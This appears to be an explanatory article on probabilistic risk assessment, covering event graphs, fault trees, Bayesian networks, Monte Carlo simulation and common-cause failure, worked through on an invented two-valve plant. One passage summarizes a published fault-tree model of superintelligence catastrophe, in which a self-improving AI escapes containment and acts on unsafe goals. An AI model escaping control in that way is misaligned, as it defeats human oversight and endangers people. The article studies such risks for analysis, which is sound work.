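# Simulating a graph of dependent events: what the resulting numbers say about the risk of catastrophe

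## What an event graph is and how it yields a probability

Probabilistic risk assessment is a set of methods for estimating how likely a disaster is when too few have happened to estimate this from their frequency. Engineers use it for nuclear reactors and spacecraft, and other researchers have applied it to nuclear war and to the catastrophes that artificial intelligence might cause. The analyst breaks the disaster into smaller events, estimates a probability for each, and combines the estimates using the rules of probability.

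An event graph is a drawing of that breakdown. Its nodes are events that either happen or do not, such as a pump stopping, an alarm staying silent or an operator misreading a dial. An arrow from one node to another means that the first event changes the probability of the second. The arrows never form a loop. Each node has a node probability, which is the probability of its event given whether each of the events pointing to it happened. The analyst uses all the node probabilities to calculate the outcome probability, which is the probability of the final event.

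Drawing the graph and putting numbers on it are separate tasks. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call them scenario building and risk estimation. They complain that work on AI tends to do one without the other. Much of the published estimation measures what an AI system can do, which is an input to a risk calculation rather than its result.

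### Three questions about risk

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) reduces a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. An answer to all three is a triplet of a scenario sᵢ, its probability pᵢ and its consequence xᵢ. The risk is the set of all triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, and preferred "probability and consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certain death of one person have the same product, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same risk. They sort the scenarios by severity and plot, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage. An event graph with a single final event gives only one point on that curve.

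Critics of an early reactor study complained that no finite list of scenarios can cover the infinitely many ways a reactor can fail. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and proposed adding one more category, "other", and estimating its probability from the evidence that nothing in it has happened yet. That evidence is strong after thousands of years of combined plant operation, but much weaker for a technology with no operating history.

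### A worked example

In a small invented example, an initiating event I puts a plant under strain, and two safeguards, A and B, are meant to keep that strain from causing a catastrophe X. The safeguards might be two relief valves from the same factory. A hidden condition C, such as a manufacturing defect, makes both more likely to fail. C is a common cause, meaning a condition that makes several events more likely at once. NASA's slides for engineers, *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training*, use much the same example, two similar valves on redundant lines, to explain how a common cause defeats redundancy.

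| Event | Depends on | Node probability |
|---|---|---|
| I occurs | nothing | 0.1 |
| C holds | nothing | 0.2 |
| A fails | C | 0.5 if C holds, 0.05 if not |
| B fails | C | 0.5 if C holds, 0.05 if not |
| X occurs | I, A, B | 1 if I occurs and both safeguards fail, otherwise 0 |

The entries for A and B are conditional probabilities. P(A fails | C) = 0.5 reads "the probability that A fails, given that C holds, is 0.5". To get the overall probability that A fails, the analyst weights each case by how likely it is:

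P(A fails) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14

The same goes for B. For the failure of both, the order of operations matters. Once the state of C is settled the two safeguards fail independently, so their probabilities multiply within each case: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if C holds and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 if it does not. Only then does the analyst average over C:

P(both fail) = 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.050 + 0.002 = 0.052

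(Multiplying 0.14 by 0.14 would be a mistake, because the failure of A is itself evidence of the defect.) The initiating event has nothing to do with C, so the last step is a plain product:

P(X) = 0.1 × 0.052 = 0.0052, or 0.52%

That is about one chance in 192. The case in which C holds accounts for 96% of this probability, although C holds only one time in five.

X is an AND combination because it needs I, the failure of A and the failure of B. If the plant instead needed both valves to work, either failure would be enough, and the two failures would form an OR combination. Their probabilities would add, minus the overlap that the sum counts twice: 0.14 + 0.14 − 0.052 = 0.228. The outcome probability would rise to 2.28%, more than four times the earlier figure, even though the numbers for I, C, A and B are the same.

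### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

Analysts lay out such a case in several ways, which differ in where they start and in which questions they make easy.

An event tree starts from the initiating event and runs forward in time. It forks at each safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure, and each path ends in a final state. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the probability at each step is conditional on everything earlier in the sequence. In the worked example, the path to catastrophe is I (0.1), then the failure of A (0.14), then the failure of B given that A has failed (0.052 / 0.14, or about 0.37). The product is again 0.0052. An analyst can avoid the 0.37 by adding a fork for C, after which two paths lead to X, with probabilities of 0.005 and 0.0002. The tree also includes paths that avoid catastrophe, such as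 the near miss in which I occurs, A fails and B holds, which has a probability of 0.0088. A plant might record such near misses long before it records a catastrophe.

A fault tree runs the other way, from an undesired event, called the "top event", back to its causes. The analyst identifies the immediate causes, then the causes of those, until reaching basic events for which data exist. Logic gates connect the levels. NASA gives the example of an AND gate for a spacecraft's electrical supply, which fails only if two fuel cells and a battery all fail. Its example of an OR gate is a valve that is closed because of a hardware fault, a human error or a test.

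The analyst can read the minimal cut sets off the finished tree. These are the smallest combinations of basic events that bring about the top event. If a cut set has only one member, that event alone is enough. The worked example has one cut set, which consists of I, the failure of A and the failure of B. For a large tree, the usual method is to calculate the probability of each cut set and add them up. The sum counts overlaps more than once, but the error is small when failures are rare. It is larger when failures are as common as those of A and B. The OR version of the plant has two cut sets, I with the failure of A and I with the failure of B, each with a probability of 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.014. Their sum is 2.8%, while the correct figure is 2.28%.

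A plain AND gate also ignores the order of events, which sometimes determines whether the system fails. NASA describes a system with a main unit, a spare, and a switch that brings in the spare when the main unit fails. The spare is useless if the switch breaks before the changeover, but a later break has no effect. For parts that fail at constant rates λ, the probability that the switch fails first is λ(switch) / (λ(switch) + λ(main)), so a switch with a quarter of the main unit's failure rate will fail before it one time in five. The analyst has to add the order condition to the tree by hand or use a special gate for it.

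Large studies combine event trees, which lay out the possible sequences of events, with fault trees, which give the probability of each system failure along the way. According to NASA, an assessment of something like the Space Shuttle can have tens of thousands of sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

A Bayesian network is closer to the event graph in its general form. It is a directed graph without loops in which every node has a table of probabilities, one entry for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of the matching entries. For the worked example:

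P(I, C, A, B, X) = P(I) × P(C) × P(A | C) × P(B | C) × P(X | I, A, B)

Five yes-or-no events have 32 possible combinations, and describing their probabilities without a graph takes 31 numbers. The graph cuts this to six, plus the AND rule for X, because it leaves out some arrows. Leaving out the arrow between A and B assumes that, once we know whether C holds, learning what happened to one valve doesn't change the probability for the other. This assumption may be false, and the calculation would still produce a result.

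A Bayesian network also lets the analyst reason from effects back to causes, which is inconvenient with either kind of tree. Suppose an inspector finds that A has failed. The probability that the defect is present rises from 0.2 to 0.10 / 0.14, or about 0.71, and the probability that B will fail rises from 0.14 to 0.37.

### The chance of an event and uncertainty about that chance

So far every node has had one exact probability. In practice, nobody knows that a defective valve fails exactly half the time, and an estimate of how often it fails is different from how sure the analyst is of that estimate.

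Kaplan and Garrick keep the two apart by giving them different names. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, even if the trials take place only in a thought experiment. A probability is a degree of belief, and they fix its scale with a lottery: a probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has that a blind draw from 1,000 numbered coupons will produce number 632 or lower. One can then have a probability about a frequency. Asked whether the next toss of a coin will be heads, a person gives a single number. Asked what share of 10,000 tosses will be heads, the same person gives a curve, tall where the share seems likely and low elsewhere. The curve contains the single number, which is its mean:

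P(heads on the next toss) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

Here φ is the frequency and p(φ) is the height of the curve at that frequency. Many curves have the same mean, so the mean alone does not determine the curve.

A report that gives only a single probability omits how much that estimate would change with new evidence. Consider two analysts of the defective valve. One is certain that such valves fail half the time, while the other thinks the rate is either 0.2 or 0.8 and considers them equally likely. Both give a probability of 0.5 that the valve will fail on the next demand. If a defective valve then fails, the first analyst's estimate for the next one stays at 0.5. The second analyst now considers a rate of 0.8 four times as likely as a rate of 0.2, so the new estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

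Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the right value of a node probability. Analysts usually express it as a distribution over possible values, and a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws values from that distribution and recalculates the graph. Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition of risk gives each scenario a probability distribution over its frequency instead of a single probability. An analyst can then say, for example, that she is 90% confident that a given level of damage occurs no more often than a stated rate.

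The scheme works most naturally for valves. A catastrophe that can happen only once has a frequency only in the thought experiment, and someone has to decide what stays the same from one imagined repetition to the next. The result is presumably the same each time if nothing varies, but if too much varies, the repetitions are no longer about this plant, or this world. Kaplan and Garrick imagine taking the proposed course of action "many, many times" and say little about how much should vary.

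### The choice of nodes, and a graph of superintelligence catastrophe

An analyst has to choose which events belong in the graph, because the arithmetic does not determine them. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the manual of the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission, treats this as a choice of two boundaries. The outer boundary sets how much of the world the model includes. If someone can't hear the telephone ring from the far end of the house, the model need only include the telephone, but if there is static on the line, the source may be many miles away. The inner boundary sets how finely to divide what is included, and for a failure probability the handbook advises stopping at components for which data can be obtained. It adds that a decision follows directly from the model behind it, so a gross error in the model becomes a gross error in the decision.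 Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which events and arrows belong in the graph and how they combine.

It is at its worst where nobody has seen the final event. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a graph for a case of that kind. They consider an AI that can improve itself repeatedly (a "seed AI") until it far exceeds human intelligence, gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. Theirs is mainly a fault tree. Near the top, an AND gate joins six conditions, every one of which must be true:

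- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible at all;
- someone creates a seed AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Below that, the tree branches through OR gates. A seed AI could have a novel design, be an emulation of a whole human brain, or be something else. Brain emulation needs three steps to succeed: scanning, translation and simulation. The tree has nodes labelled "other" throughout, much as Kaplan and Garrick recommended. The branch on human attempts at safe goals has three lines of effort, each of which can fail in five ways, either before or during the AI's rise, which makes 30 bottom nodes.

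Barrett and Baum also add decision nodes, such as review boards for risky research, with arrows to the events they might influence. This makes part of the drawing an influence diagram, which they describe as a Bayesian network with added nodes for people's choices.

The model contains no probabilities. Barrett and Baum judged many of the values highly uncertain and thought that estimating them properly would take much more research. They meant the model as a means of communication and a guide to action. They wanted it to show what could happen, where the main uncertainties are, which early events to watch for and where an intervention might help, and to give later researchers a basis for estimating probabilities. They expected to revise it and called it version 1.0.

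The gates are hard to get right even without numbers. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail or if the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, which describes an OR gate. They then restate this as a takeoff followed by a failure to contain the result, which describes an AND gate. The AND gate fits their argument better, because either barrier would stop the AI if it held.

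Barrett and Baum deliberately leave other gates undecided and mark them "AND/OR?". Researchers disagree about whether one good safety measure, such as goals that stay stable as the AI changes, would be enough or whether several have to work together. Barrett and Baum suggest running the model with each version of the gate, perhaps assigning a probability to each. For the plant with two valves, an analyst who could not tell whether one failure was enough would get 0.52% from one graph and 2.28% from the other. Weighting the graphs equally gives 1.4%, which is not the correct probability for either version of the plant.

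## How a simulation carries uncertainty from the nodes to the outcome

Monte Carlo simulation converts parameter uncertainty into a range for the outcome probability. The plant with two valves serves again as the example.

### The procedure

Once every node probability has a distribution, a computer runs a short loop:

1. Draw one value at random for every node probability from its distribution.
2. Calculate the outcome probability from those values, exactly as if they were known.
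3. Record the result and return to step 1 with fresh draws.

After several thousand rounds, the analyst averages the results to get a mean and sorts them to find percentiles. The 5th percentile is the value that 5% of the results fall below. Analysts often use the interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile as the output range.

The plant has six uncertain numbers. Let i be the probability of the initiating event and c the probability of the defect. Let a₁ and b₁ be the failure probabilities of the two valves if the defect is present, and a₀ and b₀ the same probabilities if it is absent. Step 2 is then one line:

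P(X) = i × [c × a₁ × b₁ + (1 − c) × a₀ × b₀]

One round might draw i = 0.04, c = 0.3, a₁ = 0.6, b₁ = 0.4, a₀ = 0.02 and b₀ = 0.1, which gives the outcome a probability of 0.29%. The next might draw 0.22, 0.15, 0.45, 0.7, 0.06 and 0.01, in the same order, which gives 1.05%.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use this loop to estimate the harm from cyberattacks assisted by a language model. Their step 2 involves no chance, so the results vary only because the right parameters are unknown. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) describes a different use of the loop. In his example, a business forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them, and each draw is a delay or a cost at one of those stages. Each round is then one imagined history of the business,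 and the results would vary by chance even if every parameter were known.

Purely random draws can cover an input's distribution unevenly. For example, a hundred draws have a 13% chance of missing the top 2%. Latin hypercube sampling prevents this. For a hundred rounds, the analyst cuts each input's distribution into a hundred slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice, and shuffles each input's values separately before combining them. The estimated mean of the outcome usually settles in fewer rounds than with purely random draws, especially when the outcome is close to a sum of separate effects of the inputs.

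### Distributions for the inputs

Four shapes are common.

| Distribution | What the analyst supplies | Mean | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | two positive numbers, α and β | α / (α + β) | 0 to 1 |
| Triangular | lowest a, most likely m, highest b | (a + m + b) / 3 | a to b |
| PERT | lowest a, most likely m, highest b | (a + 4m + b) / 6 | a to b |
| Lognormal | a median and a factor of uncertainty around it | above the median | anything above 0 |

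The beta distribution suits probabilities because its values always lie between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, work like counts of past cases in which the event did and didn't happen. *Bayesian Error-Bars for Belief Net Inference* (Van Allen, Greiner and Hooper, 2013) combines expert opinion with data by adding the observed counts to the expert's numbers. The variance is μ(1 − μ) / (α + β + 1), where μ is the mean, so the distribution narrows as cases accumulate. For example, Beta(1, 9) has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.09. If the event then happens once in ten more trials, the distribution becomes Beta(2, 18), which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.065.

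For the plant, suppose the probability of the initiating event follows Beta(1, 9) and the probability of the defect follows Beta(2, 8). Each valve has its own draw from Beta(5, 5) for its failure probability with the defect, and another from Beta(1, 19) for its failure probability without it. The means of these four distributions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.05, the values in the original table.

Triangular and PERT distributions appeal to analysts who work with experts, since most people can name a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. The PERT is a beta distribution scaled to lie between the lowest and highest values, and it puts more weight near the most likely value than the triangular does. The difference matters when the most likely value is much closer to one limit than to the other. If an expert answers 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5, the triangular mean is 0.187 and the PERT mean is 0.118. The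 triangular mean is 58% higher, and if the estimate is for one step in a chain of independent steps, the mean of the outcome is also 58% higher.

A lognormal distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It fits an expert's estimate such as "about 1 in 10,000, give or take a factor of 10". It has no upper limit, which causes problems for larger probabilities. With a median of 0.05 and a 95th percentile of 0.5, about 1.6% of the draws are above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

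Murray and colleagues use beta distributions for probabilities and PERT distributions for quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage in dollars. Each expert gives a lowest and a highest value and states how confident she is that the truth lies between them. The analysts fit a distribution to that confidence, so the two values are not hard limits. These distributions describe uncertainty about the average damage, not how much damage varies between attacks. Murray and colleagues therefore expect the method to underestimate total risk where the damage has a fat tail, and they advise modelling extreme damage separately.

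*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper that applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, cites evidence that an expert's best guess tends to be the most likely value of a quantity, not its mean. Combining the most likely values directly does not give a meaningful total. In the plant example, which is an extreme case, the most likely value under Beta(1, 9) is 0, so an analyst who put the most likely value of every input into the formula would get an outcome probability of exactly 0.

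### Why the mean stays where it was

If all but one of the plant's inputs stay fixed, P(X) is a straight-line function of the one that varies. For example, doubling i doubles P(X). The rule also holds for c, which appears twice in the formula, because the part in brackets can be rewritten as a₀b₀ + c(a₁b₁ − a₀b₀). Mathematicians call such a function multilinear, and *Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond* (2015) analyses Bayesian networks as one family of multilinear models.

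On a straight line, the average of the outputs equals the output at the average input. When the inputs are independent, the analyst can apply this to one input after another until only means are left:

E[P(X)] = E[i] × (E[c] × E[a₁] × E[b₁] + (1 − E[c]) × E[a₀] × E[b₀])

= 0.1 × (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05) = 0.0052

The mean is still 0.52%. Nakamura, Nishino and Yasuda (2026), in *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach*, state the general result that the expected outcome equals the outcome calculated at the mean inputs, provided the inputs are independent and no input is multiplied by itself. Each valve therefore needs its own draw. If both valves shared one draw, the formula would contain a₁², and the average of a square is larger than the square of the average. Inputs that are correlated in less obvious ways shift the mean for the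 same reason.

An analyst who wants only a single probability does not need to simulate if the inputs meet these conditions. If a simulation of such a model gives a mean clearly different from the result of the original calculation, either the simulation ran too few rounds or the calculation used medians or most likely values instead of means.

Simulation also gives the spread of the outcome probability. For the plant, the standard deviation is 0.71%, which is larger than the mean. The 5th percentile is about 0.02% and the 95th is about 1.9%, roughly a hundred times as high. Most of the results are near zero, with a long tail to the right, so the median is only about half the mean.

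The standard deviation doesn't require simulation either, because it can be calculated from the means and variances of the inputs. For the plant, a pocket calculator is enough. For larger networks, Nakamura and colleagues give an exact algorithm that runs in manageable time if the network is not too densely connected. They also prove that, for some ways of encoding a model, a computer can find the probability quickly but can't find the variance quickly unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false.

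A mean and a standard deviation don't determine the percentiles, though, because distributions with different shapes can share both. Van Allen and colleagues approximate the outcome's distribution with a bell curve. They treat the outcome as approximately linear in all the inputs together, calculate its standard deviation on that basis, and use it to set error bars on either side of the mean. They prove that this becomes accurate as data accumulate, and they found it fairly accurate in tests on a range of networks. The plant has too little data for this method. It gives a standard deviation of 0.60%, below the correct 0.71%, and a 90% interval from −0.46% to 1.50%, which includes impossible negative probabilities. For a rare outcome with poorly known inputs, simulation is the safer way to get percentiles.

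The result about means also fails for conditional probabilities, because they are ratios. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013) shows that a conditional probability depends on any single input through a fraction with at most three coefficients, so its graph is generally a curve rather than a straight line. With c = 0.2, the probability of the defect after valve A has failed was 0.71. If c is instead equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, its mean is still 0.2, but the probability is 0 in one case and 0.87 in the other, for an average of 0.43.

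Van Allen and colleagues also applied the rule for means to conditional probabilities. In *Improved Mean and Variance Approximations for Belief Net Responses via Network Doubling*, Hooper, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2012) explain that the calculation at the mean inputs only approximates the mean of a conditional probability. It gives the exact average for someone who has also used the evidence to update their beliefs about c. A is much more likely to fail if c is 0.4 (a probability of 0.23) than if c is 0 (0.05), so its failure raises the probability that c is 0.4 from 50% to 82%. The average is then 0.82 × 0.87, which is again 0.71.

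### Spread across pathways and along chains

The width of the output range depends heavily on how the graph combines its inputs. Adding inputs narrows the range in relative terms, while multiplying them widens it.

Suppose that n independent pathways lead to the same catastrophe, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that all of them are unlikely enough for the analyst to add them and ignore the overlap. The means add up to nμ. The variances also add, to nσ², so the standard deviation of the total is √n × σ. Dividing one by the other gives the relative spread:

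(√n × σ) / (n × μ) = (σ / μ) / √n

The relative spread thus shrinks by a factor of the square root of n. For one plant it is 0.71 / 0.52, or 136%. For nine such plants, each with its own independent estimates, the probability of a catastrophe at one or more of them has a mean of about 4.7% and a standard deviation of about 2.1%, a relative spread of 45%. The spread is smaller because estimates that are too high for some plants partly cancel those that are too low for others.

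This works only when the pathways are of similar size. If one pathway has a mean of 5% and eight others have means of 0.1% each, all with a relative spread of 136%, the relative spread of the total is still 117%, because almost all of the spread comes from the large pathway.

Along a chain, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. The variances on the log scale therefore add too, and the standard deviation on that scale grows by the square root of n. Take four steps, each uncertain by a factor of 3, meaning that the 95th percentile is three times the median and the 5th percentile a third of it. If each input is lognormal, the product is uncertain by a factor of

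3^√4 = 3² = 9

With a median of 0.1 for each step, the median of the product is 1 in 10,000, and the output range runs from about 1 in 90,000 to about 1 in 1,100. Multiplying the four 95th percentiles together would give 81 times the median instead of 9 times. That would require all four inputs to be at least that high at once, which has a chance of about 6 in a million if they are independent. The six conditions that Barrett and Baum joined with an AND gate would, with a factor of 3 on each, give a factor of nearly 15. (The rule is for small probabilities. A step with a probability of 0.5 cannot be three times more likely than that.)

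Longer chains also move the mean further above the median. In the four-step example the mean is 2.4 times the median, and with a fifth step of the same kind it rises above the 75th percentile. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports this pattern for a ransomware model that multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage. With inputs from human experts, the mean loss was above the 75th percentile of the simulated results. Disagreement between the experts may explain part of this, because each round of the simulation takes all its inputs from one randomly chosen expert. The paper calls its results illustrative and warns against reading them as forecasts.

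Under both rules, splitting an estimate into more parts can change the range even when nobody has learned anything new about the catastrophe. Suppose an analyst has one pathway with a mean of 1% and a relative spread of 100%. She splits it into four pathways of 0.25% each, gives each a spread of 100%, and draws them independently. The relative spread of the total falls to 50%. If she instead splits one step of a chain, uncertain by a factor of 3, into four smaller steps and gives each a factor of 3, the uncertainty rises to a factor of 9. To keep the range unchanged, she would have to choose spreads for the parts that reproduce the spread of the whole, and people who estimate the parts one by one have no particular reason to do so.

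### Sampling error and rare events

Running a finite number of rounds adds error to the simulated mean. This standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of rounds. For the plant, 10,000 rounds give 0.71% / 100, or 0.007 percentage points, and a million rounds give a tenth of that. The output range stays at about 0.02% to 1.9% however many rounds are run, because it reflects what people don't know about valves and defects, and only better evidence about the plant would narrow it.

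If the outcome is reported as "0.520% ± 0.001%" after a million rounds, the ± 0.001% covers only sampling error, not the uncertainty about the risk. Sampling error matters more when the simulation is used to check a calculation. Hooper and colleagues checked their formulas for the variance with a million draws, which should leave an error of about 0.3% in the simulated variance. In their most precise comparisons, this error was still large enough to hide differences between the formulas.

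This assumes that step 2 calculates the outcome probability exactly. The alternative is to simulate the events. In each run, the computer draws at random whether I occurs, whether C holds and whether each valve fails, and we count the runs that end in catastrophe. This is very slow for rare outcomes. At a probability of 0.52%, 100 runs have a 59% chance of producing no catastrophe. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) points out that the most likely estimate of a tiny probability is zero unless the number of runs is huge.

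The number of runs needed follows from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p). For a relative error δ, it is

N = (1 − p) / (p × δ²)

With p = 0.0052 and δ = 0.1, N is about 19,000. For small p the formula is close to 1 / (pδ²), as given in *Rare Event Simulation* (2015), so an outcome with a probability of one in a million needs about 100 million runs for the same relative accuracy. Drawing the node probabilities and calculating the outcome's probability exactly each time takes far less computation. About 190 rounds are enough to estimate the mean for the plant to within 10%, although the percentiles need many more.

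Simulating events can also lose the output range. If the computer draws new node probabilities for each run and then decides the events once, every run ends in a yes or no. The share of catastrophes still approaches 0.52%, but an analyst can't tell from the results how well that probability is known. To recover the range, the analyst needs an outer loop that draws node probabilities and an inner loop that simulates many runs with each set. Murray and colleagues mention this as a possible extension, which they left out to keep their model simple.

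Exact calculation isn't always practical. The computation required can grow exponentially with how densely the nodes are connected, and some models are computer programs with no formula to evaluate. In those cases, the analyst can use importance sampling, which simulates an altered model where the rare event is more frequent and then weights each occurrence to correct for the alteration. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) reports that this usually reduces computation by many orders of magnitude.

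In the plant, the analyst could make the initiating event certain and count each catastrophe as 0.1 of one. The estimate is still correct on average, and the number of runs needed for 10% accuracy falls from about 19,000 to about 1,800. Also raising the probability of the defect from 0.2 to 0.7, and adjusting the weights to match, reduces the number to about 630. Raising that probability to 0.99 increases the number to about 6,200, because catastrophes without the defect are then very rare in the altered model but each carries 80 times its former weight, so the estimate jumps whenever one occurs.

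## Dependence between events and between estimates

Two valves can fail together because something in the plant affects both. Two estimates can also be wrong together because the analyst based both on the same evidence. The plant example includes the first kind of dependence through the hidden defect, but its simulation left out the second because it drew every input independently.

### Events that fail together

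Each valve in the plant fails with a probability of 0.14. An analyst who knew this but didn't know about the defect would multiply 0.14 by 0.14, then by 0.1 for the initiating event, and get 0.196%. The correct figure is 0.52%, more than two and a half times as high.

The error grows as the plant adds more valves of the same make, if all of them have to fail before the plant is in danger:

| Number of valves | P(all fail), if independent | P(all fail), with the defect | Ratio |
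|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0196 | 0.0520 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.0251 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 0.00038 | 0.0125 | 33 |

If the valves were independent, each extra one would divide the probability by about seven. The third and fourth valves each only halve it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the case where the defect is present, and a defective valve fails half the time.

For the plant that needs both valves to work, assuming independence overstates the risk instead. It gives a probability of 0.14 + 0.14 − 0.0196 = 0.260 that at least one valve fails and an outcome probability of 2.60%, while the correct outcome probability is 2.28%. A common cause makes the valves tend to fail together, so at least one fails less often. This kind of dependence therefore raises the risk at an AND gate and lowers it at an OR gate.

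Reactor analysts look for common causes by asking what a set of components share, such as a design, an installation crew, a maintenance schedule or a damp room. They can then model the cause explicitly, as the defect node does, which requires them to identify it and estimate its probability. They can also model common causes implicitly, using a parameter for the share of failures that strike several components at once. This can cover causes nobody has identified, if there are records of how often components have failed together.

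The simplest implicit model is the beta-factor model. It splits a component's failure probability q into a part βq, which takes out the whole group, and a part (1 − β)q, which affects that component alone. Suppose that each of two pumps fails with a probability of 0.01 and that one tenth of the failures are shared. Then:

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)² = 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108

If the pumps failed independently, the probability of losing both would be only 0.0001. The shared tenth of the failures makes that loss about eleven times as likely. A third pump would reduce the probability of losing every pump only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, and no number of further pumps could bring it below 0.001. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software company's manual, omits the second term because it neglects multiple independent failures.

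The model assumes that the common cause always disables every component, which is often too pessimistic. For two valves, a β of about 0.30 reproduces the correct probability of 0.052 that both fail. For three valves, the same β gives 0.043 instead of the correct 0.025, because the defect doesn't always make every valve fail. Nuclear analysts mostly use models with more parameters, such as the alpha-factor model, which has a separate fraction for failures of exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. They estimate these fractions from operating records, which a new technology doesn't have.

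A common cause also changes what one component's failure implies about the others. When inspectors find a deficiency in a component, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, adjusts that component's failure probability in its risk model. It also adjusts the probability of common-cause failure, since the same deficiency could have affected every redundant component. In the NRC's experience, this second adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the deficiency's risk significance. In the example plant, if valve A has failed and the analyst leaves valve B's failure probability at 0.14, the outcome probability rises from 0.52% to 1.4%. If she also accounts for A's failure making the defect more likely, it rises to 3.7%.

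### Estimates that are wrong together

Now suppose there is no defect. Two safeguards of the same make fail independently, both with the same probability p. The analyst doesn't know p exactly and represents this uncertainty with a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which has a mean of 0.1. In each round, a simulation could draw one value of p for both safeguards or a separate value for each.

Apostolakis and Kaplan explained in 1981 why separate draws are a mistake. There is only one unknown number here, and if it is higher than the analyst thinks, it is higher for both safeguards. With separate draws, a high value for one safeguard often meets a low value for the other, which can't happen in reality. With a single draw, the probability that both fail is p², and its mean is

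E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p) = 0.0100 + 0.0082 = 0.018

Separate draws give 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, a little over half the correct value. For four safeguards, the gap is much wider:

E[p⁴] = (1 × 2 × 3 × 4) / (10 × 11 × 12 × 13) = 0.0014

Separate draws give 0.0001, which is too low by a factor of 14. Most of the correct mean comes from the few rounds in which p is large. At p = 0.4, for example, the probability that all four safeguards fail is 0.026, which is 256 times the probability at p = 0.1.

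This is shared-knowledge dependence, in which uncertain inputs rest on the same evidence or assumption and so tend to be wrong together. Nuclear analysts call it state-of-knowledge correlation. Nothing in the plant connects the two safeguards, but if one fails, the analyst learns something about p, and her probability that the other will fail rises from 0.10 to 0.18.

In the full plant example, the valves come from the same factory, so an analyst would probably estimate their failure probabilities from the same data. She should then draw one value for both valves if the defect is present and another for both if it is absent. The mean outcome probability rises from 0.52% to 0.58%:

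0.1 × (0.2 × 0.273 + 0.8 × 0.0048) = 0.0058

The standard deviation rises from 0.71% to 0.84%. The effect on the mean is modest because there are only two valves and the estimate for defective ones, Beta(5, 5), is fairly narrow relative to its mean. The effect is much larger when the distribution is wide. If p is lognormal and uncertain by a factor of 3, the mean of p² is 1.6 times the square of the mean of p, and if it is uncertain by a factor of 10, the ratio is about 7.

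According to NRC guidance on uncertainty in reactor studies, ignoring this dependence understates both the mean risk and the uncertainty about it. The guidance requires analysts to include the effect or justify treating it as negligible. It also describes how the error can enter when a large fault tree has so many cut sets that analysts discard those below some threshold of probability. With a threshold of 0.001, they would discard the failure of all four safeguards, because 0.1⁴ is 0.0001. The correct mean is 0.0014, which is above the threshold, but a later simulation would omit the cut set even if it shared draws properly.

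If a model has redundant components whose estimates come from the same data, the simulation's mean should differ from the result of a single calculation at the mean inputs. Deng (2018) describes rough agreement between the two figures as a common observation, but in such a model it suggests that someone drew the estimates separately, even though it could be mistaken for evidence that the software works.

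Wilson and Hunt (2000) dispute the standard treatment. They argue that people in the field misunderstand what counts as correlated data, and that the theory gives overly conservative answers even when analysts apply it as intended. They think treating the data as uncorrelated is more realistic and still overestimates how often the group fails.

Whether that is right seems to depend on what the distribution describes. If Beta(1, 9) expresses uncertainty about a single failure probability shared by all safeguards of this make, the analyst should draw it once. If it instead describes how much individual safeguards differ in quality, two safeguards picked at random have separate failure probabilities, so separate draws are correct and the mean probability that both fail is 0.01. Failure data that combine many plants usually reflect both uncertainty about the shared probability and differences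 between safeguards, so the correct figure is probably between 0.01 and 0.018.

Shared knowledge matters at OR gates and in sums too, though there it mainly affects the spread, because errors in different pathways no longer cancel as fully. If every pair of the n pathways has a correlation of ρ, then

relative spread of the total = (σ / μ) × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

For the nine plants, a correlation of only 0.1 between the estimates raises the relative spread from 45% to 61%. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 101%, and if all nine plants use the same estimates, it is 136%, the same as for a single plant. At a correlation of 0.1, the relative spread never falls below 43%, however many plants are added.

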